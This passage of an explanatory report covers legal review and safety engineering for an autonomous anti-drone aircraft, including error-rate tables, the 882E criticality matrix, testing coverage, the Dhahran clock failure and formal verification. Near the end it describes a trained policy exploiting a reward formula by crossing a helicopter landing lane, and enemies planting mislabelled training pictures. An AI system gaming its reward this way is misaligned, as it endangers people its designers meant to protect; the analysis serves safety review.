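The policy may also fail to account for doubt. The Protocol requires attackers who are unsure whether a normally civilian object is serving a military purpose to presume that it is not. If the network passes on the label "attack drone" whether its confidence is 55 or 99 per cent, the policy will treat both cases alike. The lawyers could require the network to pass on its confidence too, and testers would then have to check that labels reported with 99 per cent confidence are correct about 99 times in 100.

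### Telling an attack drone from a light aircraft

Suppose a flying club near the base sends about 12 light aircraft a day past the runway. Testers run the complete software against 10,000 simulated passes and check a sample of them against flights by real aircraft. The figures, again invented, come out like this:

| Setting | Simulated passes | Wrong decisions to intercept | Real passes per day |
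|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, seen from the side | 6,000 | 0 | 8 |
| Daylight, head-on | 2,500 | 5 | 1 |
| Dusk and dawn | 1,500 | 15 | 3 |

The overall error rate is low, at 20 in 10,000, but 15 of those 20 errors come at dusk and dawn, when the policy attacks 1 light aircraft in 100. At this airfield, that would mean about one wrong attack a month, any of which could kill a pilot. If operators caught 8 in 10 wrong labels, there would be about one wrong attack every five months.

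A careful lawyer would also question the row with no errors, because a system with a true error rate of 1 in 5,000 could well make none in 6,000 passes. The lawyer would ask whether the simulator included gliders and microlights. The table has no row for night, perhaps because the club doesn't fly then. But an air ambulance might, so the lawyers have no basis for approving attacks at night.

They would then ask what else a defender could feasibly check. Many light aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that identifies them to air traffic control. The defender could also check size, since a Cessna 172 has a wingspan of 11 metres and a Shahed-136 attack drone has one of about 2.5 metres. The radar measures distance and the camera measures apparent width, so a few lines of conventional code could estimate the wingspan. If the designers left out such a simple check, the state would find it hard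 to argue that it had taken feasible precautions.

On this evidence the lawyers might approve the aircraft with conditions:

- It may attack by itself only in daylight. At other times it follows the object and waits for the operator to approve the attack.
- It may not attack by itself anything that is wider than 5 metres or that broadcasts a civil transponder code.
- The operator must have a direct line to the club's control tower.

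The last condition matters because at dusk the operator works from the same unclear image as the camera network. A person's approval adds little unless that person has information the software lacks.

The width limit has a military drawback. Ukraine has turned A-22 light aircraft into long-range attack drones, and against an enemy that did the same, the airfield aircraft would have to wait for its operator. Engineers should build the limit into the code instead of leaving it to a manual, and testers should repeat the 10,000 passes with it in place.

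### Error rates as a legal limit

A general rule based on such figures, such as no more than 1 wrong attack in 10,000 encounters, would give developers a target and prevent lawyers from approving a bad weapon by calling its errors acceptable. The Department of Defense has taken a step toward such a rule. Its directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversee research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous weapons. These would be internal limits, though, and using a weapon that met them could still be illegal in some places.

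The objection to a general legal limit is that the law judges attacks in context. Suppose the authorities close the airspace, and only one lost pilot a month enters it. Even at the dusk error rate, the aircraft would wrongly attack a pilot about once in eight years. The lost pilot is as much a civilian as anyone from the flying club, but a commander who expects a raid every night could reasonably accept that risk. The military advantage also varies from attack to attack, which a single number can't reflect.

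Comparing the machine with a trained crew using the same sensors provides useful evidence of what is feasible, but it can't settle the matter, because the law sets no permitted error rate for crews either. A gun crew that shot down one of the club's aircraft every month would soon be removed from its post.

An error rate makes more sense as a condition for one weapon in one place. Measuring it also has a legal consequence, because the law generally judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them. An honest mistake need not be a violation, but once testers have reported that the aircraft attacks 1 light aircraft in 100 at dusk, a commander who sends it up at dusk beside a flying club can't claim that such an attack was unexpected.

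### Lawyers and technical evidence

Few lawyers are trained to spot flaws in test results. A developer could raise a system's average score by adding many easy simulated runs in good light, without reporting a false number. There appears to be no published study of how well weapons lawyers catch this. They need help from a tester who does not work for the developer, and they need to see the results of each run.

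In September 2026, delegates in Geneva debated how closely tests should match real use. Australia and Ukraine wanted the text to require realistic simulations. Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary", because other methods may establish a weapon's performance, according to the United Nations transcript. That is reasonable for a simple weapon that has been through many live trials, but it isn't feasible to test an armed interceptor by flying 10,000 light aircraft at it. Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, asked for tests in "representative and anticipated" environments. It warned that looser wording would allow tests in a narrow range of places unlike those where the weapon would operate.

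The same meeting debated whether the weapon must be predictable and explainable. Some governments objected that existing law contains no such requirements. Utrecht's delegate replied that the rules on precautions and proportionality depend on predictability, because both presume that the attacker can foresee what an attack will do. The reply is convincing, and it also suggests how much explanation is enough. Australia said a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. By that standard, the lawyers need to know when the policy goes wrong and how often, but they don't have to understand its 20,228 trained numbers.

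Lawyers and engineers also need to discuss the same situations. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (Lopez Conte, 2026) introduces a collection of scenarios from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, about possible uses of autonomous weapons and the difficulty of keeping them lawful. A legal team could ask the testers for performance figures on each of a set of scenarios like these.

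### Retrained policies

If engineers retrain the camera network on winter pictures, the lawyers' table no longer describes the current system. The GGE on LAWS draft would have states review any modification with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. By September the discussion had moved to "substantial" changes. Britain preferred "material" because it is the more familiar term in legal review. Ukraine regards the rule on modifications as a safeguard against misuse and opposed merging it with the rule on new weapons.

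A reviewer can't tell from these adjectives how many more errors would count. It would be more practical to treat every retrained version as changed until testers have run the same 10,000 passes and compared the results row by row. If the errors at dusk rise from 15 to 40, the lawyers should review the new version, but if every row holds steady, they can simply record that. This works only if the developers don't train on the test passes and the passes still resemble real traffic.

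Wood and Hamilton warn that testing can take longer than building the next version, and this applies to legal review too. Lawyers can save time by approving a range of performance in advance, so that a version within the range needs only a short check. This would not work for a policy that keeps learning in flight, because there would be no fixed version to test. The draft asks states to ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and it specifically mentions real-time machine learning.

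### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also said each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States has also resisted new binding rules. Turkey wants any document to remain a framework that records where states agree.

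They are right that the law has no gap in coverage, since the rules on distinction and proportionality apply to a learned policy just as they apply to a rifle. But there is no agreed standard for how much evidence a legal review needs, so one state's lawyers may demand 10,000 passes by light aircraft while another's may accept a demonstration in good weather. Austria raised a similar concern at the preparatory meeting, warning against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

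The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a binding treaty that would take some of these judgements away from reviewers. It would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and would restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank would qualify, but a farmer's lorry would not, because it becomes a military target only through its use, for instance when soldiers load it with drones.

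The restriction suits what a camera can do, since software can learn to recognise a tank but can't see what a lorry is being used for. It would also simplify the legal review. It would have a drawback at the airfield, where the aircraft could ram a purpose-built attack drone without asking for approval, but perhaps not a converted light aircraft diving on a barracks. For the truck hunter, the lawyers would have to decide whether attacking a launcher with a driver in the cab counts as targeting a person directly. The ICRC's proposal is still the clearest way to avoid the worst cases, because it doesn't depend on every state measuring error rates honestly.

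### The Geneva decision of November 2026

On 21 November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the expert group meets, decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a majority had wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Experts have two years to draw up the text, which any one state can block because it requires consensus.

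The decision therefore changes nothing yet for a lawyer reviewing the airfield aircraft. A later instrument might change the lawyer's duties if its drafters start from the elements that the expert group agreed on 4 September, which include legal reviews. Earlier drafts had listed reviews among the things states "should" do in addition to their legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, objected that Article 36 already requires them. The September text used "must" instead. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, said it reads "must" as covering only the obligations each state already has, and it applied that reading specifically to legal reviews. On that reading, the United States would have no new obligations.

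The drafts that led to the September text also did not set an error rate or require anyone to publish a review. The December 2025 version encouraged states to exchange their practices voluntarily, which Britain considers the most valuable part of the paragraph on new weapons. Exchange would help smaller states that have no procedure of their own if experienced states share their methods, not just which office approves a review.

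Deleting one paragraph from an earlier draft directly weakens reviews. The paragraph would have had states refrain from making, buying or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, with exceptions for training and countermeasures. A state therefore couldn't have built or bought a weapon that failed its review. The remaining prohibitions concern use, so a state could stockpile a weapon that its own lawyers had rejected. Chile and New Zealand were among the states that regretted the deletion in a later session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

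The agreed definition may also widen what lawyers have to review. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can select and engage a target. The lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this could include even sensors and software that might feed into an attack, and that Article 36 might then require states to review them too. At the airfield, the ground radar supplies the policy's inputs and clearly belongs in the review. A civilian weather radar 50 kilometres away that occasionally passes data to the base is a harder case, and Sari notes that it is unclear whether governments meant to include such things.

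## Reviewing the code for safety

The lawyers' 5-metre limit protects the flying club only if the aircraft's code enforces it, so safety engineers check that it does, even when a sensor fails or a message arrives late. They also look for possible accidents unrelated to choosing targets, such as a motor starting while a mechanic is holding the propeller.

### The standard in force

American safety engineers work from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as Military Standard 882E. The latest amendment, Change 1, is dated 27 September 2023, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists that version as current. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, told an industry conference that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group could recommend replacing it with a civilian standard or revising it in stages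 as 882F and 882G. Neither revision appears to have come out by early December 2026, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in a safety supplement dated 1 May.

### From a hazard to a level of rigour

The engineers begin by listing hazards, the conditions that could lead to an accident. They consider the hardware, the software, the people who will use the aircraft and every stage of its life from manufacture to disposal. Each hazard goes into a tracking database that the contractor and the government can read. An authorised official must accept whatever risk remains before the aircraft exposes anyone to a known hazard.

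One entry for the airfield aircraft would be "strikes a friendly aircraft". The engineers first rate how bad the result could be. In the 2012 text, a hazard is Catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost $10 million or more. It is Critical if it could put three people in hospital, cause a permanent partial disability or cost at least $1 million. Marginal covers injuries that cause someone to miss a day's work and losses of at least $100,000, and Negligible covers anything less. A careful team would list striking a friendly surveillance drone worth $200,000 as a separate entry, because it is only Marginal, while striking a helicopter with a crew is Catastrophic.

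For a mechanical part, the engineers would then estimate how often it fails. They can count broken bolts, but programmers usually write a piece of software for one application, and there is no history from which to calculate its failure rate. The standard therefore has engineers rate how much control the software has over the hazard. It defines five software control categories:

1. **Autonomous:** the software controls dangerous equipment, and there is no planned, safe way for anyone or anything else to notice an error and step in.
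2. **Semi-autonomous:** the software controls the equipment, but an independent safeguard has time to step in. This category also includes displays on which an operator must act immediately to prevent an accident.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant:** someone or something else must complete the software's command, and several independent safeguards cover each dangerous condition.
4. **Influential:** the software informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting.
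5. **No safety impact:** the software neither controls anything dangerous nor supplies safety information.

Directive 3000.09 uses "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" differently. In the directive, "semi-autonomous" means that an operator picks the target. A weapon that the directive classes as autonomous can contain software from all five categories.

Severity and control category together give the software criticality index, in which 1 is the most demanding:

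| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour. At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, the architecture, the detailed design and the code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the analysis of the detailed design. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no analysis or tests.

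To use the matrix, the engineers trace the hazard to each software function that could contribute to it. For striking a helicopter, the result could look like this:

| Software function | How it could contribute | Category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Labels the helicopter as an attack drone | 2 | 1 |
| Policy | Chooses "intercept" despite a correct label | 2 | 1 |
| Operator's screen | Freezes on an old picture | 2 | 1 |
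| Call-off code | Ignores or delays the button press | 2 | 1 |
| Flight schedule display | Leaves out a helicopter due that evening | 4 | 3 |
| Maintenance log | Cannot contribute | 5 | 5 |

The code for the operator's screen needs as much analysis as the policy, because an operator can't call off an attack in time if the screen is ten seconds behind.

Category 2 assumes that the operator has time to intervene. In a raid by twelve drones the operator does not, so the policy moves up to category 1. The index is 1 in either category because the hazard is Catastrophic.

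Reviewers should reject a contractor's argument for category 3 if it rests on the operator, the width check and the transponder check all standing between the policy and a collision. The operator and the width check both depend on the camera that feeds the network, so a dirty lens could defeat them and the network together. The transponder check is independent, but military helicopters often switch their transponders off in wartime. If reviewers accepted category 3, the index would fall to 2 and the contractor could skip the code analysis.

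A programme can also skip tasks required at index 1, so an index of 1 doesn't guarantee that anyone analysed the code. If it skips any of them, the standard requires it to record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then either pays for the work or asks for formal acceptance of a High risk, with the agreement of a representative of the users. If the engineers complete the tasks, they use the results to reassess the hazard, according to slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association.

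The standard also ranks the remedies. The best is to remove the hazard through design, followed by altering the design to reduce the risk, adding protective features, adding warnings and, last, relying on procedures and training. A width limit built into the code is a protective feature, while telling crews to ground the aircraft whenever they expect a helicopter is a procedure. The standard advises against relying on procedures alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards.

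MIL-STD-882E is less specific about what "analysis of code" involves, and refers engineers to a separate handbook. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) similarly argues that the standard gives little detail on which remedies suit which level of risk, and proposes borrowing from the car industry's safety standard. The vagueness matters most for learned components. The standard defines software to include "computer data", which covers the policy's 20,228 trained numbers, but it does not explain how to analyse them.

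### Reading and testing the code

Reviewers usually begin with requirements tracing. They link every safety requirement to the part of the design that meets it, the lines of code that implement it and the test that checks it. This exposes any requirement that has no test. Reviewers also trace in the other direction, from each piece of code to the reason it exists. They might find, for example, that a programmer added a mode that lifts the 3-kilometre limit for a trade show demonstration and forgot to remove it.

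In the design review, reviewers look at how the parts work together. The concept requires the aircraft to turn away within 500 milliseconds of the button press. Suppose the operator's computer takes 50 milliseconds to send the command, the radio takes 100, the aircraft may wait another 100 before checking for commands, and the control surfaces need 200 to start the turn. The total is 450 milliseconds, which meets the requirement. But if the radio loses the first message and waits 250 milliseconds before resending it, the total is 700, and the aircraft turns too late even though every part works as its designers intended.

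Reviewers then read the critical code line by line, at perhaps 150 lines an hour. They could find the fault in the policy code that turns a broken distance reading into "intercept", or a mix-up between metres and feet that extends the 3-kilometre limit to nearly 10 kilometres.

Coding rules make this reading easier by banning constructions that often go wrong. A team might forbid programs from requesting more memory in flight, because the request could fail. It might also require code to check that every sensor value is a real number before using it.

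Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They can find places where two parts of a program wait for each other forever, where the result depends on which part runs first, or where the program writes past the end of its reserved memory. The tools are fast and consistent, but they produce false alarms, and programmers who see too many start to ignore warnings about real problems.

They are also poor at finding code that runs smoothly and does the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines such faults as behaviour that breaks the unwritten rules of how the software should work. The paper compares four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. A model could be a useful extra reader of the airfield aircraft's code, but someone would still have to tell it that distances are in metres if no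 document or code comment specifies this.

### Measuring how much the tests exercise

Structural coverage is the share of the code that a set of tests exercises. The simplest measure counts the lines that ran. For the most critical software, aviation engineers use a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage. Engineers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the other conditions stay the same.

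The lawyers' daylight rule and the concept's range limit give a decision with three conditions:

```python
may_attack = in_range and (daylight or operator_approved)
```

One test is enough to run this line. Testing every combination would take eight. Four tests achieve modified condition/decision coverage:

| Test | In range | Daylight | Operator approved | May attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
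| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in range, tests 1 and 3 only in daylight, and tests 3 and 4 only in approval. The outcome changes within each pair, so each condition affects the outcome. The number of tests avoided grows quickly as conditions are added, and a decision with ten conditions may need only 11 tests instead of 1,024.

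Tests with full coverage can still miss a serious fault. If the programmer leaves out the brackets, the operator's approval permits an attack at any distance, because Python evaluates `and` before `or`. The faulty line still passes all four tests with full coverage. Replacing test 2 with one at night, out of range and with approval would expose the fault and keep full coverage. Reviewers therefore need to check which tests the team chose as well as the coverage percentage.

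Coverage is even less informative about the policy. The function that chooses an action has no branches, so running it on a single input executes every line and gives 100 per cent coverage.

Reviewers also inject faults. They disconnect the camera during a chase, freeze the radar feed, delay messages or flip single bits in memory, and then check that the aircraft breaks off the chase. These tests exercise the emergency code, where bugs can go unnoticed for years because it rarely runs in normal flight.

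People who did not write the software should do some of this checking. A programmer who misreads a requirement will probably write a test with the same misreading, and the test will pass. An independent team that writes its own tests from the requirements is more likely to notice the mistake. Independent checking costs money and takes time, so it makes sense to concentrate it on the functions at index 1.

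### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery that should have protected the area never fired at the missile. In a 1992 report, Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

The Patriot's computer counted tenths of a second from the moment it was switched on, and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is a fraction that never ends, as one third is in decimal. The computer stored only the first 24 bits and so lost about 0.0000000954 of a second at each count. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

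- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 counts a second = 3,600,000 counts
- 3,600,000 counts × 0.0000000954 seconds = 0.34 seconds

After detecting a missile, the radar predicted where it would appear next and searched only that area. An error of 0.34 seconds shifted the area by 687 metres, according to the auditors. The radar found nothing there and dismissed the Scud as a false alarm.

The radar compared two times, so an identical error in both would have largely cancelled out. But programmers had earlier introduced a more accurate conversion in only some parts of the code, as the computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in 1992. This partial repair made the old error dangerous because the errors in the two times no longer cancelled.

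A normal test would probably have missed the timing error. After eight hours it was only 0.027 seconds, which moved the search area by 55 metres, and the designers hadn't expected batteries to run for days without a restart. Israeli users reported the problem two weeks before the attack. The Army then warned its crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer, which took only a minute or two, would have fixed the problem temporarily. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

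A reviewer could have found this fault by hand, by asking how long the system would run and multiplying the error by that time. The same check applies to the airfield aircraft, because its ground radar may run for months. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by 20 millionths of a second every second, or 12 seconds in a week. If the aircraft resets its own clock before each flight and nothing synchronises it with the radar's clock, after a week the aircraft may fly towards where a drone was 12 seconds earlier.

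### Accidents in which nothing breaks

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) finds hazards that come from how people and machines control one another. The Department of Defense's guidebook for testers recommends it for autonomous systems. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent, then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback returns. For each command in the diagram, they consider four ways it could be unsafe, then work out what might cause each one.

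The operator's call-off command might produce this list:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't come | The screen shows "attack drone", so the operator sees no reason to press the button |
| It comes when it does harm | The aircraft was about to pass below a helicopter and now climbs into it |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The aircraft is already too close to turn away |
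| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The aircraft breaks off, and a tenth of a second later the policy chooses "intercept" again |

In the last example, the button, the radio and the policy all work, and the aircraft turns away within half a second, but the concept never required it to stay away. Line-by-line reading might not reveal this, because the fault is in how two pieces of code work together, and each looks sensible on its own.

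The guidebook describes a 2023 case in which Bowers and Thomas applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already passed the mandatory airworthiness and safety checks. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. During some handovers, it was unclear whether the human or the software was in control, and the manoeuvre intended to make the handover safe may itself have been unsafe.

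This is good evidence that the usual checks miss problems, though it is one case and nobody can tell how many of the 50 issues would have led to an accident. The guidebook also warns that the results depend heavily on the analysts' skill. STPA produces no probabilities or severity ratings, so the engineers still have to rate each new hazard using the 882E matrix.

### Keeping critical code apart

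A typical military aircraft contains far more code than anyone can review at index 1. Code isolation reduces the amount that needs this level of review by separating critical software from the rest, so that a fault in the maintenance log, for example, can't stop the flight code. The guidebook also recommends separate development environments. Isolation is attractive mainly because it lets engineers change non-critical software quickly, with only light testing. It costs more at the start and works well only if the designers have divided the system into modules.

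The Air Force has adopted this approach in two sets of design rules that separate mission software from safety-critical flight systems, according to *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026). This lets a service replace an aircraft's autonomy software without redoing all the work on its flight controls.

On the airfield aircraft, engineers could put the flight code, the call-off code and the legal limits on one computer and the policy on another. The policy's computer would send only one of four words: intercept, follow, hold or break off. The first computer would check each "intercept" against the range, width and daylight limits before acting on it. Engineers could then retrain the policy without changing those checks.

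Software outside the protected computer can still be critical, including the policy, which changes most often and which engineers would like to update quickly. The camera network and the policy stay at index 1 wherever they run. A helicopter seen head-on may look narrower than 5 metres, and if its transponder is off, only the camera network and the policy can keep the system from attacking it.

### Proving that code is correct

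If the critical and non-critical programs share a computer, the barrier between them is also software, and a fault in it breaks the isolation. The barrier is therefore one of the parts worth the effort of formal verification, in which engineers state a property mathematically and use software to prove that the program always has it. The proof covers every sequence of events that the mathematical description allows, while a test covers only one.

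For the airfield aircraft, the property could be that after the operator presses the button, the flight code never receives "intercept" until the operator releases the aircraft. A tool called a model checker would check every possible order of button presses, lost messages and restarts in a simplified model of the system. It would quickly find the case in which the policy resumes the attack. It would also catch the missing brackets if someone used it to check that the aircraft never attacks out of range.

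Such proofs have taken a great deal of expert work. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, later used seL4 on an uncrewed helicopter and gave professional hackers access to the camera software. They could not get from there to the flight controls.

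AI has reduced the work needed to formally verify code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company and a partner, Theorem, had the AI model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, and that Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). That is far more than people could read, but they don't need to, because a small program checks each step. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that this makes proof a very good use of language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

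The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates what the October proofs establish. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification describes, while the October proofs show only that programs finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing a built-in check. They cover 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

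Given a broken distance reading, the policy code runs normally and returns "intercept". A proof that the code never crashes would therefore succeed without revealing the fault, because a proof covers only the property someone specified. A programmer could first add a check that the distance is a real number. Trying to prove that this check never fails would then expose the fault.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes this argument about AI-written proofs in general. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, which would benefit if the remaining difficulty were one that experts can solve. But they appear to be right that the hard part has moved from constructing proofs to choosing which properties to prove and which assumptions to make.

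Assumptions can also fail in the layers beneath the verified code. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a formally verified cryptographic library that gave wrong results because of a bug in a lower layer of code it depended on. Bhargavan, whose company makes verified libraries, accepts in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that developers must be precise about what they have proved and what they merely trust. A reviewer of the airfield aircraft should ask for a list of each. The developer might reasonably list the compiler, the processor and the radio driver as trusted, and the reviewer would then know to test those three.

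These methods suit conventional code such as the flight software and the call-off logic. Proving properties of neural networks and monitoring them in flight raise separate problems.

### Code written by AI

AI now also writes much of the code that reviewers examine. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, encourages developers to use AI coding tools and sets conditions. Developers remain fully accountable for whatever an AI tool produces. The department treats the output as "unverified input" that must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function.

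The instruction requires reviewers to look for security weaknesses, safety implications, logical errors, subtle bugs, badly implemented security controls, and copyright and licence problems. Projects must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. If engineers later discover that one version of a model tends to leave out brackets, they can use this record to find the code it generated.

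The rule on human approval may apply even to the flight schedule display, whose criticality index of 3 does not require analysis of its code. Under 882E, a function is safety-critical if the possible accident is Catastrophic or Critical. If the instruction uses the term in the same way, a person must approve AI-generated changes to the display.

Human approval does little to make code safe if nobody has time to read it. A reviewer who checks 150 lines an hour needs 20 hours for 3,000 lines, which an AI tool can produce in a morning. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's instruction suggests personnel could be blamed if things go badly. That gives developers a reason to be careful, but it could also lead a manager under pressure to appoint someone to sign for code that nobody has properly read. A military service could prevent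 this by limiting how many lines one person may approve in a day, but the instruction sets no such limit.

An official at a US Navy weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, told GovCIO Media that teams there reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before it reaches production (*Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*). The figure doesn't show how much of the rejected code was dangerous rather than untidy, or how many faults were in the code the teams kept.

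The instruction also covers tests that AI writes. A tool that misinterprets the range limit could leave out the brackets and then write the four tests that miss the error. Reviewers should have someone else write the tests for index 1 functions, or at least use a different model and give it only the requirements. Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people read it. That could work well for the call-off code, but a person would still have to approve the property being proved, which takes one sentence to write and is easy to get wrong.

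The instruction exempts early prototypes because it doesn't cover software that a service pays for from its research and prototyping budgets until the software moves into acquisition or operational use. The airfield aircraft could therefore reach its first formal safety review with thousands of lines of AI-written code and no record of which model wrote them. Keeping that record from the first day would take little effort, but reconstructing it two years later would be very hard.

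## What code review cannot show about learned behaviour

Engineers can complete all the analysis and tests required at index 1 for the airfield aircraft's policy and still not know whether the aircraft will attack a helicopter. Even if every line of the code is correct, the aircraft's behaviour depends on the numbers set in training.

### Where the usual checks fail

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI with hand-written rules as "just software", which testers can handle with standard methods. It considers comprehensive testing no longer feasible for many learned components, because a small change in the input can change the output, and the output depends in complicated ways on the training data.

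The first difficulty is writing the requirements. A tester can check "turn away within half a second", but "recognise an aircraft" has no complete specification, because nobody can list every pattern of pixels that shows a helicopter. Engineers use labelled pictures instead, and a network can label nearly all of them correctly for the wrong reason. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems gives the example of a vehicle that brakes whenever its camera picks up a certain shade of red, because its network learned the colour of stop signs but not their shape. If photographers took every helicopter picture over woodland and every drone picture against clear sky, the airfield aircraft's camera network might learn to tell trees from sky. It would score well on other pictures from the same collection, but fail when a helicopter appeared against the sky.

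The effects of small changes to the training data are also hard to predict. A programmer who corrects one line of conventional code can usually work out which functions the change affects. But when engineers add 500 winter pictures to a collection of 100,000, training may adjust every number in the network, which can improve results in snow and worsen them at dusk.

### Evidence from training

Reviewers therefore examine how the engineers produced the trained numbers, and what the finished component does in each condition. In the airfield aircraft they might find problems like these:

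| What reviewers examine | What they might find |
|---|---|
| Training data and their origin | Only 60 of 30,000 helicopter pictures show dusk, and 4,000 came from a website that can't name the photographers |
| Objective or reward | The formula gives points for speed and takes none away for flying near other aircraft |
| Training record | Engineers trained 20 policies and kept the one with the best score on the final test |
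| Version of the trained numbers | The file on the aircraft is newer than the one the testers used |
| Performance by condition | Nearly all the errors occur at dusk |

The shortage of dusk pictures would help explain the errors at dusk, and training on more dusk pictures might reduce those errors. The pictures of unknown origin are a security problem, because an enemy could have planted some with false labels.

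Choosing the best of 20 policies is normal practice, but the top score is probably partly due to luck, so the chosen policy needs a test that wasn't used to select it. Reviewers can also ask the engineers to repeat the training with different random starting numbers. If four of five new policies avoid helicopters and the fifth rams them, the training method is unreliable, even if the chosen policy has behaved well so far.

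Version control is the easiest item to get right. A standard program can calculate a short fingerprint from the file of trained numbers, and changing a single number changes the fingerprint. Each time the aircraft starts, its software can compare the file's fingerprint with the approved one and prevent takeoff if they differ.

Civil aviation's demands are more detailed. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, expects developers to quantify how well a learned component will perform on new data, and to show that it stays stable throughout its operating conditions, including rare cases. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, note that no finite set of tests can establish this for a large range of inputs. They also report that developers have reconciled machine learning with conventional aviation assurance only for some applications, and only up to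 the middle of its five levels. A component that could destroy a helicopter would need a higher level. The industry's standard for machine learning, ED-324, is still a draft. EUROCAE's *WG 114*, the web page of the group writing it, gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

American military reviewers have the least guidance on reinforcement learning, the technique that produced the airfield policy. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI leaves a fuller discussion of it to later editions.

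### A reward for the wrong behaviour

Each picture used to train the camera network has a correct label, so engineers can count the network's mistakes. The policy makes ten choices a second, and nobody can write down the right answer for each one. Engineers instead write a reward, which is a formula that scores what happens in a simulated engagement, and the training program adjusts the policy to raise that score.

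Suppose the reward gives 100 points for destroying a drone and subtracts 1 point for each second the engagement lasts. A drone approaches from beyond the lane that helicopters use to land. If the policy chooses "intercept" at once, the aircraft it controls cuts across the lane and hits the drone after 20 seconds, for 80 points. If it chooses "follow" until the drone has passed the lane, the engagement takes 32 seconds and scores 68. Training therefore favours crossing the lane. If the simulator contains no helicopters, crossing causes no harm in training, and the results look excellent.

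An engineer who notices this might add helicopters to the simulator and a penalty of 1,000 points for a near miss, but that may not be enough. If none of the policy's 24 inputs describes other traffic, it has to make the same choice whether or not a helicopter is there. With one near miss in every 500 crossings, the penalty averages only 2 points, so crossing scores 78, still more than the 68 for waiting. The penalty would have to exceed 12 × 500 = 6,000 points before training favoured waiting.

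If the penalty is very large, the policy may learn to avoid it by hardly ever attacking. It would be better to give the policy the positions of nearby helicopters, or to close the lane to it with conventional code.

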